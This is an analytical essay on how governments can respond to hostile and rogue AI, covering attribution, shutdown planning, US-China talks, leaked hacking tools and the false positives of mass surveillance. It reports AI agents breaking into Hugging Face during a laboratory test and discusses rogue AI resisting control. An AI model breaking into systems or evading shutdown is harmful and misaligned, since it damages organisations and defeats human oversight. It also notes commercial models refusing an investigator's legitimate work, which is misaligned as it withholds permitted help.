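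An exercise like this is not evidence of how likely the scenario is, because its designers decided that the AI had already spread. But attribution is difficult in practice. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that AI agents had broken in, but could not say which model they used, and OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July. If the agents had damaged a power grid instead, officials might have spent those days wondering whether their country was at war.

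Hugging Face used AI in the investigation to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. That model was probably weaker at hacking than the models that broke in, but it was good enough to reconstruct what they had done.

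### Preparing without neglecting human attackers

Vermeer found no reliable way to stop a rogue AI after it had spread, and concluded that preventing such a crisis is essential. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible ways to contain their systems, and that governments help keep model weights secure. A rogue agent that can't get the weights of the best models would have to use a weaker one.

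Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise. Stock exchanges already halt trading in a similar way when prices fall too quickly. If an AI resisted control, the response would escalate from isolating a few systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, cutting power. Governments could also make sure that people can switch off energy systems by hand, without relying on software that an AI might control.

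Stockpiles of food and medicine, along with backup power supplies, would make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher points out that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people can survive it. The same supplies would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

Planning for a robot insurgency could still distract governments from the people who attack computers today. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that experts thought AI had so far changed cyberattacks only gradually. Attackers still relied mainly on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and flaws already known to defenders, because these methods worked. The July break-in does not refute this, because it was a laboratory accident, not a crime.

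The objection is much weaker against basic security measures than against weapons designed only for use against a rogue AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the July attack used familiar techniques, though its speed and autonomy were new. It recommends giving each account only the access it needs, replacing credentials often and watching for unusual activity. Companies have reason to do all of this regardless of rogue AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence would work whether it was acting alone or for a hostile state, though the title acknowledges that building them would be difficult.

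Preparations that work only against rogue AI have to justify their whole cost by themselves. Suppose a rogue AI would cause $1 trillion of damage, and a response team that costs $10 million a year would reduce that by a tenth, or $100 billion. The team is worth paying for if the yearly chance of such an event is above

$10 million / $100 billion = 0.01%

or one in 10,000. A $5 billion-a-year programme to build hunter/killer AI, with the same effect, would need a yearly chance above 5%. Nobody can estimate these chances well, but a government doesn't have to think a rogue AI likely to justify the team. It would need much better evidence to justify the hunter/killer programme, and the same $5 billion could replace a great many outdated computers that human criminals attack every day.

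## Can one government do this alone?

In the months before December 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI told their government that some of the cryptography protecting the internet had mathematical weaknesses that had not been publicly known. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

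*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing order in which the public heard about this. On 30 November, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on some of the new standards, which outside cryptographers judged impractical. On 2 December, the NSA called for older encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately, and cited private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, it joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

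### Depending on companies for a warning

Fixing these weaknesses requires no AI. The United States published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and any government can use them. Governments did not know that switching to them had become urgent, though the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, may have. It issued its call only after the companies had come forward.

The companies told Washington first. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Most other governments presumably found out from the NSA's public announcement.

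A company that can break widely used cryptography could in principle read other people's secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to try, since they have a great deal to lose and the government could easily act against them. Theft of the findings or the models is a more realistic worry. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but other governments can't verify this.

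They also have to trust that the next company will report what it finds. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said it was critical that AI companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". If reporting rests on such a commitment rather than a law, a company short of money or angry with the government might report late. The government, which consulted with both companies on what to disclose and when, could also abuse the arrangement by asking for silence while its own spies used the weakness. The NSA kept quiet for years about the flaw that later made WannaCry possible, though this time it warned people.

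The warning is useful only to organisations that can act on it before someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose the companies release the models in January 2027. If open-weight models again take three to ten months to catch up, a model of similar general ability would become available for anyone to download sometime between April and November. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems by the end of June, and in critical systems sooner, so they might finish in time, but a ministry that had scheduled the work for 2030 would not. Similar general ability might not be enough to repeat the discovery, but other researchers now know there is something to find. Replacing the cryptography also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and could decrypt later.

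### Countries that rent their AI

Governments outside the United States and China depend on foreign companies and on the governments that control those companies. Woodward and Rogoyski, computer scientists at the University of Surrey in England, use the American order of June 2026 as an example. The order covered even foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell them from American users, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the ban on Mythos.

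Allied governments and businesses had no warning and usually no remedy under their contracts. Buying through a large cloud company didn't help them, because the order applied to the model's supplier. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The practical damage was probably modest. Fable had been on sale for three days when the order arrived, so few defenders can have come to rely on it, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most successful break-ins still come from basic security failings. Their argument is about what happens once hospitals and power companies have built their defences around such a model. A government ministry generally can't lie about its nationality as criminals do, so attackers may keep their access when defenders lose it.

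Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States for decades. Russia revived its system, and China built one too. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

Copying that response in AI would be harder, because a frontier model is out of date within months, while a satellite lasts for years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and expect single training runs for the largest models to pass $1 billion by 2027. In an index they cite from the think tank CNAS, the 50 top-ranked models all come from the United States or China, and about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A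 country that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies therefore often still depends on American chips.

States can afford other kinds of independence. A state can run an open-weight or licensed model for its ministries and essential services, on computers it controls, for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a team to test models independently costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of open-weight models in case a supplier or a foreign government cuts off the downloads. Attackers can also use the published weights to run a model that no one can switch off, but a worldwide ban on open-weight releases would take this backup away from states too.

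### What keeping pace could mean for Nigeria

Boko Haram's AI teams used ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial chatbots. The Nigerian army could match these tools cheaply by buying the same subscriptions, but that wouldn't stop an attack by 20 fighters on a remote base.

Trying to match the companies that make the chatbots would be a terrible use of Nigeria's money. For $3 billion, the low end of the price range for one large computing cluster, Nigeria could equip 750 bases with the integrated counter-drone systems that Lyammouri and Milnes priced at about $4 million per base over five years. Even a $100 million computing centre costs as much as equipping 25 bases. Nigeria's government also has computers to defend, and criminals attack small states too. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. But an older AI model and quick repairs would be enough for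 most of that defensive work.

Nigeria can't buy information about how the fighters use AI. The companies that run the chatbots hold the records of what Boko Haram asked, and nearly all of those companies are in the United States. The US government can order them to close accounts or hand over records, but the Nigerian government has to ask. An agreement under which AI companies told the Nigerian authorities about suspicious accounts might therefore help more than any model of Nigeria's own, provided that the authorities could follow up the leads and did not use the arrangement against peaceful opponents.

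In the essay collection that opens with Chan's, Qi Haotian warns that in countries with weak enforcement, even a small group with AI could cause disruption that spreads across borders. If that is right, richer countries have a selfish reason to help those countries, but they often don't help enough.

### Why states leave the work to each other

Suppose two states face the same hostile group, and either could disrupt it by finding and arresting its suppliers. A state loses 6 by acting, and each state gains 4 every time either one acts. If both act, each gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2.

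| | B acts | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A acts** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A waits** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

If B acts, A gets 4 by waiting and only 2 by acting. If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and loses 2 by acting. A therefore waits in either case, B does the same, and the group carries on undisturbed. Adding more states increases the waste without changing any state's incentive. With ten states, acting would take 6 from the state that acts and produce 40 in total benefits, but every state would still wait.

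Changing the numbers slightly helps explain why real governments do sometimes act. A state that the group attacks more than any other might value disruption at 10, and would then act alone. States may also act if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each of the two states stops acting for good once the other has failed to act. Waiting then yields 4 once and nothing afterwards, while acting yields 2 every year, so acting is the better choice if the arrangement has a better than even chance of surviving each year. But each state must be able to see what the other did, which is difficult when the work consists of secret intelligence or safeguards inside a company's software.

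Guarding one's own territory has the opposite problem, because it can push attacks onto neighbours. Suppose a state spends 4 on defences that are worth 6 to it, and the attackers respond by doing 4 worth of extra damage next door. The state gains 2 and its neighbour loses 4. If both build defences, each ends up with 6 − 4 − 4 = −2, which is worse than if neither had. Yet each is better off building them whatever the other does. In *Counterterrorism* (2005), the economists Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler used a game of this kind to explain why governments favour guarding over disruption even when disruption would leave them all better off.

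There is evidence that attackers switch targets. In 1993, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, but that terrorists took more hostages in other ways. Their 2006 study found that international terrorism shifted towards the Middle East and Asia after the attacks of September 2001. It found a shift towards poor countries only in attacks that killed or injured Americans.

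The countries around Lake Chad have a joint force to fight Boko Haram, which operates there. Niger left the force in March 2025, saying it wanted to strengthen security at its oil sites. Its departure fits the theory well, although Niger had also been quarrelling with Nigeria since Niger's 2023 coup.

AI may weaken the diversion effect in computer crime. A burglar who avoids a house with an alarm tries the one next door because there isn't time for both. The attacker in Amazon's report behaved the same way, giving up on well-protected networks and going after easier ones. But if an attempt costs about £65 and needs hardly any human attention, a gang can try every network it can find, and better security at a hospital in Leeds doesn't make an attack on a hospital in Lagos more likely.

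Some protection also spreads across borders by itself. When one company pays to have a flaw in PHP repaired, the repair works in every country, so a single rich government could do much of this work for everyone. Restrictions on models are different, because the most permissive country largely decides what everyone can download. No government alone can prevent the resulting "safety arbitrage", Chan's term for users turning to whichever American or Chinese model has the weakest limits.

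### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China make nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement between them would cover most of the supply. Their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved to politics and trade. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another official conversation.

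After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent proposed a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. People disagreed about what the protocol should become. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted an agreement that would probably limit China's AI development and modestly limit America's. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with red lines that included use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas too ambitious and recommended regular exchanges between technical experts, with no concessions from either side.

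The United States and China began talks on AI in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue that would meet again by November, along with a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

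The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue there would also cover methods of testing models, The Straits Times reported. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. That rule covers the two countries' own armed forces, whereas his proposal in May had been about terrorists and criminals. After both interviews, it was still unclear whether the incident channel was working.

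Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new limits and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the two leaders' goodwill. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

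### Is cooperation worth the trouble?

Neither the United States nor China wants a criminal gang to shut down its banks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* lists non-state threats among the first subjects for talks, because officials can discuss them in technical terms and the two countries' interests generally align. Chan suggests that the governments share what they know about people who have tried to misuse models, including example prompts, which could reveal a plot that neither country would spot by itself. A hotline could also let one government deny an attack that somebody else had disguised as its work. According to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials think the talks would also give Washington a better idea of China's advances and weaknesses.

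In the two-state game, even a modest exchange could matter. If sharing test methods halved the cost of acting from 6 to 3, each state would gain 4 − 3 = 1 by acting alone and would no longer need a promise from the other. This is the best argument for the approach MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, in which each side adopts measures for its own reasons. But that approach can't produce measures that still cost a country more than it gains by taking them.

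Restricting open-weight models is one of those. Nearly all of China's models are open, and its companies use them to win customers around the world. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore advise Washington not to press Beijing on this, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China back. They still want experts to work together on making open models safer. Their advice is sensible if the aim is to keep the talks going, but it does not address the main way a non-state actor can get a capable model that no one monitors.

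In *AI Dialogue with China*, the free-market think tank R Street supports talks but worries that they will achieve too much. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention "both started that same way", and argues that if America agreed to limit its companies, other countries could use the time to catch up. By contrast, Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, expects controls to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, because AI has no large, distinctive buildings for inspectors to look for. He doubts they can do so while they are using the same technologies against each other.

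Governments find it easier to agree on a communication channel than to use it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled partly on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

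The weaknesses in cryptography show how hard it would be to decide what to report. Chinese banks presumably use some of the affected algorithms, so criminals who found the weaknesses could rob those banks too. But if the United States told Beijing exactly which algorithms were weak before replacing its own, it would help Chinese spies as much as Chinese banks. For discoveries like this one, each government may be willing to give the other little more than the general advice to switch that it gives the public.

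### The example of Resolution 1540

The United Nations has dealt with a similar problem before. In April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to make such activity a crime, to secure and account for dangerous materials, and to control its borders and exports. The resolution binds all UN members, whether or not they have signed the treaties on these weapons.

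It already applies to a group that uses AI to make a biological weapon, because it covers the weapon regardless of the tools used to make it. A version for AI could require states to punish anyone who knowingly helps an armed group use AI in an attack, and to make companies protect the weights of their most capable models. These duties would be useful and wouldn't require anyone to decide which ordinary uses of AI to forbid.

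The duty to account for dangerous materials would not carry over to models that anyone may lawfully download. The resolution also calls for "appropriate effective" laws without defining the phrase, much as Trump and Xi left "minimum" undefined. A committee collects reports from each government, but it has no inspectors. Nearly every state has reported its laws at least once, but these reports are little evidence that anyone enforces them.

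The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so one on AI would need trust that their talks have not yet built. Other governments might resent such a resolution. Several complained in 2004 that the Council's 15 members were making law for the whole world, and the rules on AI would come largely from the two countries whose companies sell the models.

Resolution 1540 recognises that some states can't afford to comply. It invites richer states to offer help, and the committee tries to match offers with requests. But offering help is voluntary, so the same problem arises as in the two-state game. A donor pays the whole cost of training police or securing a laboratory in another country, while every country the attackers might have reached gets some of the benefit.

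## Can the response leave people less safe?

A government's response to hostile uses of AI can make people less safe. Criminals can get hold of a hacking tool meant for use against them, and a programme that alarms a rival can start an arms race. A government in a hurry may rely on AI that it can't control, and a government that searches everybody's data for terrorists may harm a great many innocent people. Other responses, such as offline backups and quicker repairs, carry almost none of these risks.

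### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows. The agency kept the flaw secret so that it could keep using the tool, but somebody stole EternalBlue. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool on the internet. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread between computers, demanding $300 to $600 to unlock each victim's files.

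WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the NHS. The attack locked 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, some because they had shut down their email as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and hospitals in five areas sent emergency patients elsewhere. A security researcher prevented further damage by activating a kill switch that evening, which stopped the attack.

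The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience* later estimated that the attack cost the NHS £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT work. These estimates are rough because nobody collected the data at the time, and the £19 million figure assumes that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week.

Days after the attack, Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft to the American military losing some of its Tomahawk missiles. Microsoft wanted governments to report software flaws to the companies that can fix them instead of stockpiling them. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a thief can copy a hacking tool any number of times, but overstates it in another, because a free software update can make the tool useless and a missile has no similar fix.

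Every infected NHS organisation had either not installed that fix or was running a version of Windows that no longer got regular updates. The NSA therefore shares the blame with the people who ran those computers. If it had reported the flaw years earlier, slow organisations would have had years to install the fix. But the NSA would have lost a source of intelligence whose value the public can't judge.

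Murphy and Stone attribute WannaCry to North Korea, so the attack shows one state's tool reaching another state. A more recent case went further.

### The iPhone kit that reached criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit for breaking into iPhones through three groups of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using it on selected targets. By summer, suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals in China had put it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit spread but suspects a market in second-hand hacking tools.

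Coruna is probably American, at least in part. Rocky Cole of the phone security company iVerify, quoted in Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), judged from the code that the US government was very likely behind it and that it had cost millions of dollars. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, two former employees of the American contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its Trenchant division had built at least some of Coruna.

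Schneier also repeats speculation that a Trenchant employee sold the kit to Russia. This is unproven, but such sales do happen. In February 2026 an American court sentenced a defence contractor's former general manager to 87 months in prison for selling eight hacking-tool components to a Russian broker for up to $4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contractor was supposed to sell the components only to the United States and selected allies. The department did not connect them to Coruna.

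Criminals were still using Coruna in November 2026, along with another leaked kit called DarkSword. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an iPhone that DarkSword began to infect when an advertisement loaded. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 web domains to one advertising campaign that used kits from both families and had targets in over 47 countries. Nobody seems to know how many phones the criminals got into, so the harm is hard to compare with WannaCry's.

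The remedy is again an update. Coruna doesn't work on the latest iPhone software, and WhatsApp plans to make people with vulnerable iPhones update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026).

AI played at most a small part in this. Google noticed comments that a language model might have written in the criminals' own additions to the kit. The expensive part came from professionals, and the finished kit was probably worth much more to these criminals than a chatbot.

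Governments that use AI to search for flaws could end up with many more secrets to lose. If each tool has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tools leaks is

1 − 0.98^n

which is 18% for ten tools and 64% for 50. Real leaks are not independent, because one thief may take the whole collection. A stolen model that is good at finding flaws would be worse still, since repairing one flaw would not stop it from finding the next.

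As AI models get better at finding software flaws, agencies also have more reason to report the flaws they know about instead of keeping them secret. If a rival's model is likely to find the same flaw within months, an agency that says nothing gains only a few months of spying and leaves its own country's hospitals exposed.

### How a rival sees the programme

An AI agent that can break into a ransomware gang's servers can probably break into some government ministries too. The government that builds it may intend to use it only on the gang, but a rival cannot verify this, and intentions can change quickly. This can start a security dilemma, in which the rival builds a similar agent and both governments become easier to attack.

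Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reported in May 2026 that the United States and China were both testing how well frontier models could hack, potentially for use against each other. The NSA, which carries out much of America's spying, was trying out Mythos. The Chinese government can't tell from the outside whether such tests are meant to protect American networks, disrupt criminals or prepare to spy on China, and they may be meant for all three.

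How far the reaction goes depends on how strongly each side responds. Say that one government spends an extra $1 billion on AI for hacking, and that each side then answers every extra dollar it sees with r dollars of its own. If r is below 1, the two sides together eventually spend an extra

$1 billion / (1 − r)

That is $2 billion if r is 0.5 and $10 billion if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, spending grows without limit. Nobody has measured r for AI, and secrecy complicates it, because a government that can't see what its rival spends may assume the worst.

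In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal military and commercial secrets. They propose that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or adding technical markers. Companies might join to win government contracts. The proposal could work for drones and other visible weapons, but it looks much less promising for hacking, where one model can serve both military and civilian purposes and a state that wants to spy has a strong incentive to leave the marker off.

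Governments can also avoid this problem by choosing measures that don't threaten other countries. Mueller, writing in the same collection about how to protect AI projects, notes that making them more resilient poses little or no threat to other countries, and that being able to identify attackers is desirable whatever else a state does. Making hospitals and power grids more resilient also poses little or no threat. A rival might still worry that a well-protected country would feel freer to attack, but it would have much more reason to worry about an arsenal of hacking agents.

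### Do terrorists and criminals drive military AI?

Even without terrorists and criminals, the United States and China would almost certainly keep testing models for hacking, because they would still want to spy on each other. In November 2026, Bessent defended America's lead in AI as protection against Chinese models. For the great powers, then, non-state threats probably do more to justify such programmes than to cause them. Nobody can test this, but stopping terrorists is certainly easier to defend in public than breaking into Chinese ministries.

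Other countries and programmes are responding to non-state threats rather than to competition with China. Mali and Niger are fighting insurgents, and much of the work on screening DNA orders exists because a small group might try to make a pathogen.

Armed groups may also drive the great powers' programmes indirectly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that small wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, and that as knowledge of what it can do spreads, the great powers compete harder to have it. Kempkey and her co-authors think this is likely, though such wars often involve states as well as armed groups.

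If a programme's main target is a rival state, legislators should ask whether it makes that rivalry safer. They shouldn't count its cost as money spent on stopping criminals, who may be much cheaper to stop in other ways.

### Pressure to deploy AI too soon

Kempkey and her co-authors also suggest that conflict makes governments and armed groups more likely to use AI they can't properly control. They describe three ways this could happen:

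- People who fear losing a war skip safety work that would take time or make the AI less capable.
- A state worn down by a long war gives AI jobs that officials used to do, such as sorting intelligence or coordinating supplies, along with the access and authority those jobs require.
- When something goes wrong in a war zone, outsiders may not notice, may not be able to tell that AI caused it, and may have nobody on the ground who can safely switch it off.

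They call this the "most speculative" of the paper's three main hypotheses and decline to quantify it. It depends on safety work meaningfully reducing speed or performance, which may not be true of future models. It also assumes that commanders fear defeat more than they fear an unreliable weapon, but a war could just as well make them more cautious. They add that AI might strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption, and that satellite images make war zones easier to watch. They also aren't sure that these conflicts add any pressure beyond that of ordinary competition over AI.

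That last doubt is serious. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a company laboratory in peacetime, during a test without many of the usual safeguards. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. If so, poorly tested AI could reach governments with or without a war. Kreps sees less danger in speed. She thinks a long period in which nobody knows what a rival's AI can do might cause more miscalculation than a fast and open race. But a race to deploy AI against terrorists or spies would be mostly secret.

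Haste can also be the right choice. A government might have an AI agent that would prevent $20 million a month in damage from criminals. Testing it for six months before using it would then cost $120 million. If the tests reduced the chance of a $2 billion failure from 10% to 2%, they would save an average of

(10% − 2%) × $2 billion = $160 million

and be worth the wait. If the agent would prevent $40 million a month, waiting would cost $240 million, and the government should go ahead. It can therefore make an expensive mistake by overestimating the monthly damage, which is easy to do in the weeks after an attack.

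A government can usually choose partial use. It could let the agent watch the network and raise alarms from the first day, but give it the power to shut systems down only after the tests. This would provide some of the benefit immediately while keeping the worst failures unlikely.

### Searching a whole population for plotters

AI can read messages, recognise faces and connect records far faster than any police force. Subrahmanian expects it to strengthen counterterrorism and increase the risks of surveillance. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, investigates how intelligence agencies, mainly in Britain, already use it. The campaign group concludes that they appear to use AI on vast amounts of public and private data, and that the software can probably assess people's moods, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out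 targets.

The words "appear" and "probably" are needed here because the agencies disclose so little that Privacy International had to work from leaked documents, vague government tenders and public statements. It found that British law exempts the agencies from many rules that apply to other public bodies, and that they use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". These findings are good evidence that outsiders can't check what the agencies do, but much weaker evidence of what that is. They don't show how many plots AI has helped to stop or how many innocent people it has harmed.

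Even an honest agency with excellent software faces a problem of arithmetic. Imagine a country of 10 million people, 100 of whom are plotting an attack. A program correctly flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. It finds 99 plotters, but it also flags

1% × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000 innocent people

Only about one in every 1,000 people the program flags is a plotter. The program is accurate, but innocent people so outnumber plotters that even a small error rate means many of them are flagged. If officers spent ten hours checking each flagged person, the work would take a million hours, or nearly 600 officers for a year. Any of the 99 flagged plotters who happened to be near the end of the queue might attack before officers reached them.

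The table compares this search with two others. In the last row, the police look only at people they already know to have links with violent groups.

| Who the program searches | Share of innocent people it wrongly flags | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10 million people | 1% | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
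| All 10 million people | 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 5,000 people with known links, 50 of them plotters | 1% | About 50 | About 50 | 50% |

Defenders of mass surveillance can point to the middle row. If AI wrongly flags a hundredth as many innocent people, the police have about 1,100 people to check, which is manageable, and they find nearly every plotter. The narrow search finds only half of the plotters because it doesn't cover the other 50.

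That improvement may be out of reach even with better AI, though, because there have been too few plotters for a program to learn what they look like. Plotters also differ from one another and try to behave normally, so even 99% detection is a generous assumption. A second program that checks the first one's results would help only if it made different mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same messages and phone records.

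Innocent people who are investigated may lose a job, a visa or months of their lives. They may also become less willing to talk to the police, who often depend on tips from a suspect's family and neighbours. A search meant to find more plotters could therefore lead the police to miss some they would otherwise have found.

Deliberate abuse is a different problem, and more accurate software would make it worse. The expense of paying officers to listen to calls used to limit how many critics a government could follow, and AI removes much of that expense. Privacy International cites reports that in early 2025 the US government used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent supporters of Hamas, in a programme known as "Catch and Revoke". A student could lose a visa just for expressing an opinion, though the programme's supporters would call it counterterrorism. The same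 software can look for any other opinion a government dislikes.

### The dangers of doing nothing

A government that avoided all these risks by doing nothing would leave people exposed to attackers. WannaCry is also an example of this. In July 2016, two official reviews warned the Department of Health that cyberattacks could cut off access to patients' records and recommended replacing old systems. The department had some work under way, but it did not publish its formal reply until July 2017, two months after the attack.

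Inspectors had assessed the computer security of 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. NHS Digital, the body that ran the assessments, had no power to make the trusts improve. It sent urgent alerts about the repair in March and April 2017, but the department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. According to the National Audit Office, the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures, such as installing the repair or managing their firewalls properly.

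The NSA's secrecy helped to create the danger, and the health service's slowness left hospitals open to it. Fixing either problem would probably have prevented much of the harm in England. The health service could have acted faster without losing intelligence, alarming a rival or putting anyone under surveillance. In May 2018 new regulations gave the department more power to act against trusts that neglect their security, an increase in state power that few patients would object to.

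### Safeguards that lower the risks

The simplest protection against leaks is for agencies to report flaws to the software's makers unless they have a strong reason to wait. In November 2017 the White House published rules for weighing that decision. A stricter version would put a time limit on each secret. After six months, say, an agency would have to report the flaw or argue again for keeping it secret. Agencies would sometimes lose a useful tool this way. The rule would also have to cover contractors, since Coruna's known history begins with a surveillance company's customer.

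An AI agent on a government network can start with few permissions and be given more as it proves reliable. It might, for instance, be allowed to disconnect a single laptop by itself but need a person's approval to shut down a hospital's records. In an attack that spreads within minutes, waiting for approval could allow serious damage. The government should therefore decide in advance which few emergencies justify letting the agent act without approval.

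For surveillance, a government can require a judge's approval before an agency searches a particular person's data, which keeps the search closer to the last row of the table. An independent inspector with a security clearance could measure how many innocent people the software flags, even if the results must stay secret. Parliament can also write an end date into any new surveillance power, so a power adopted in the weeks after an attack expires unless legislators renew it when they are calmer.
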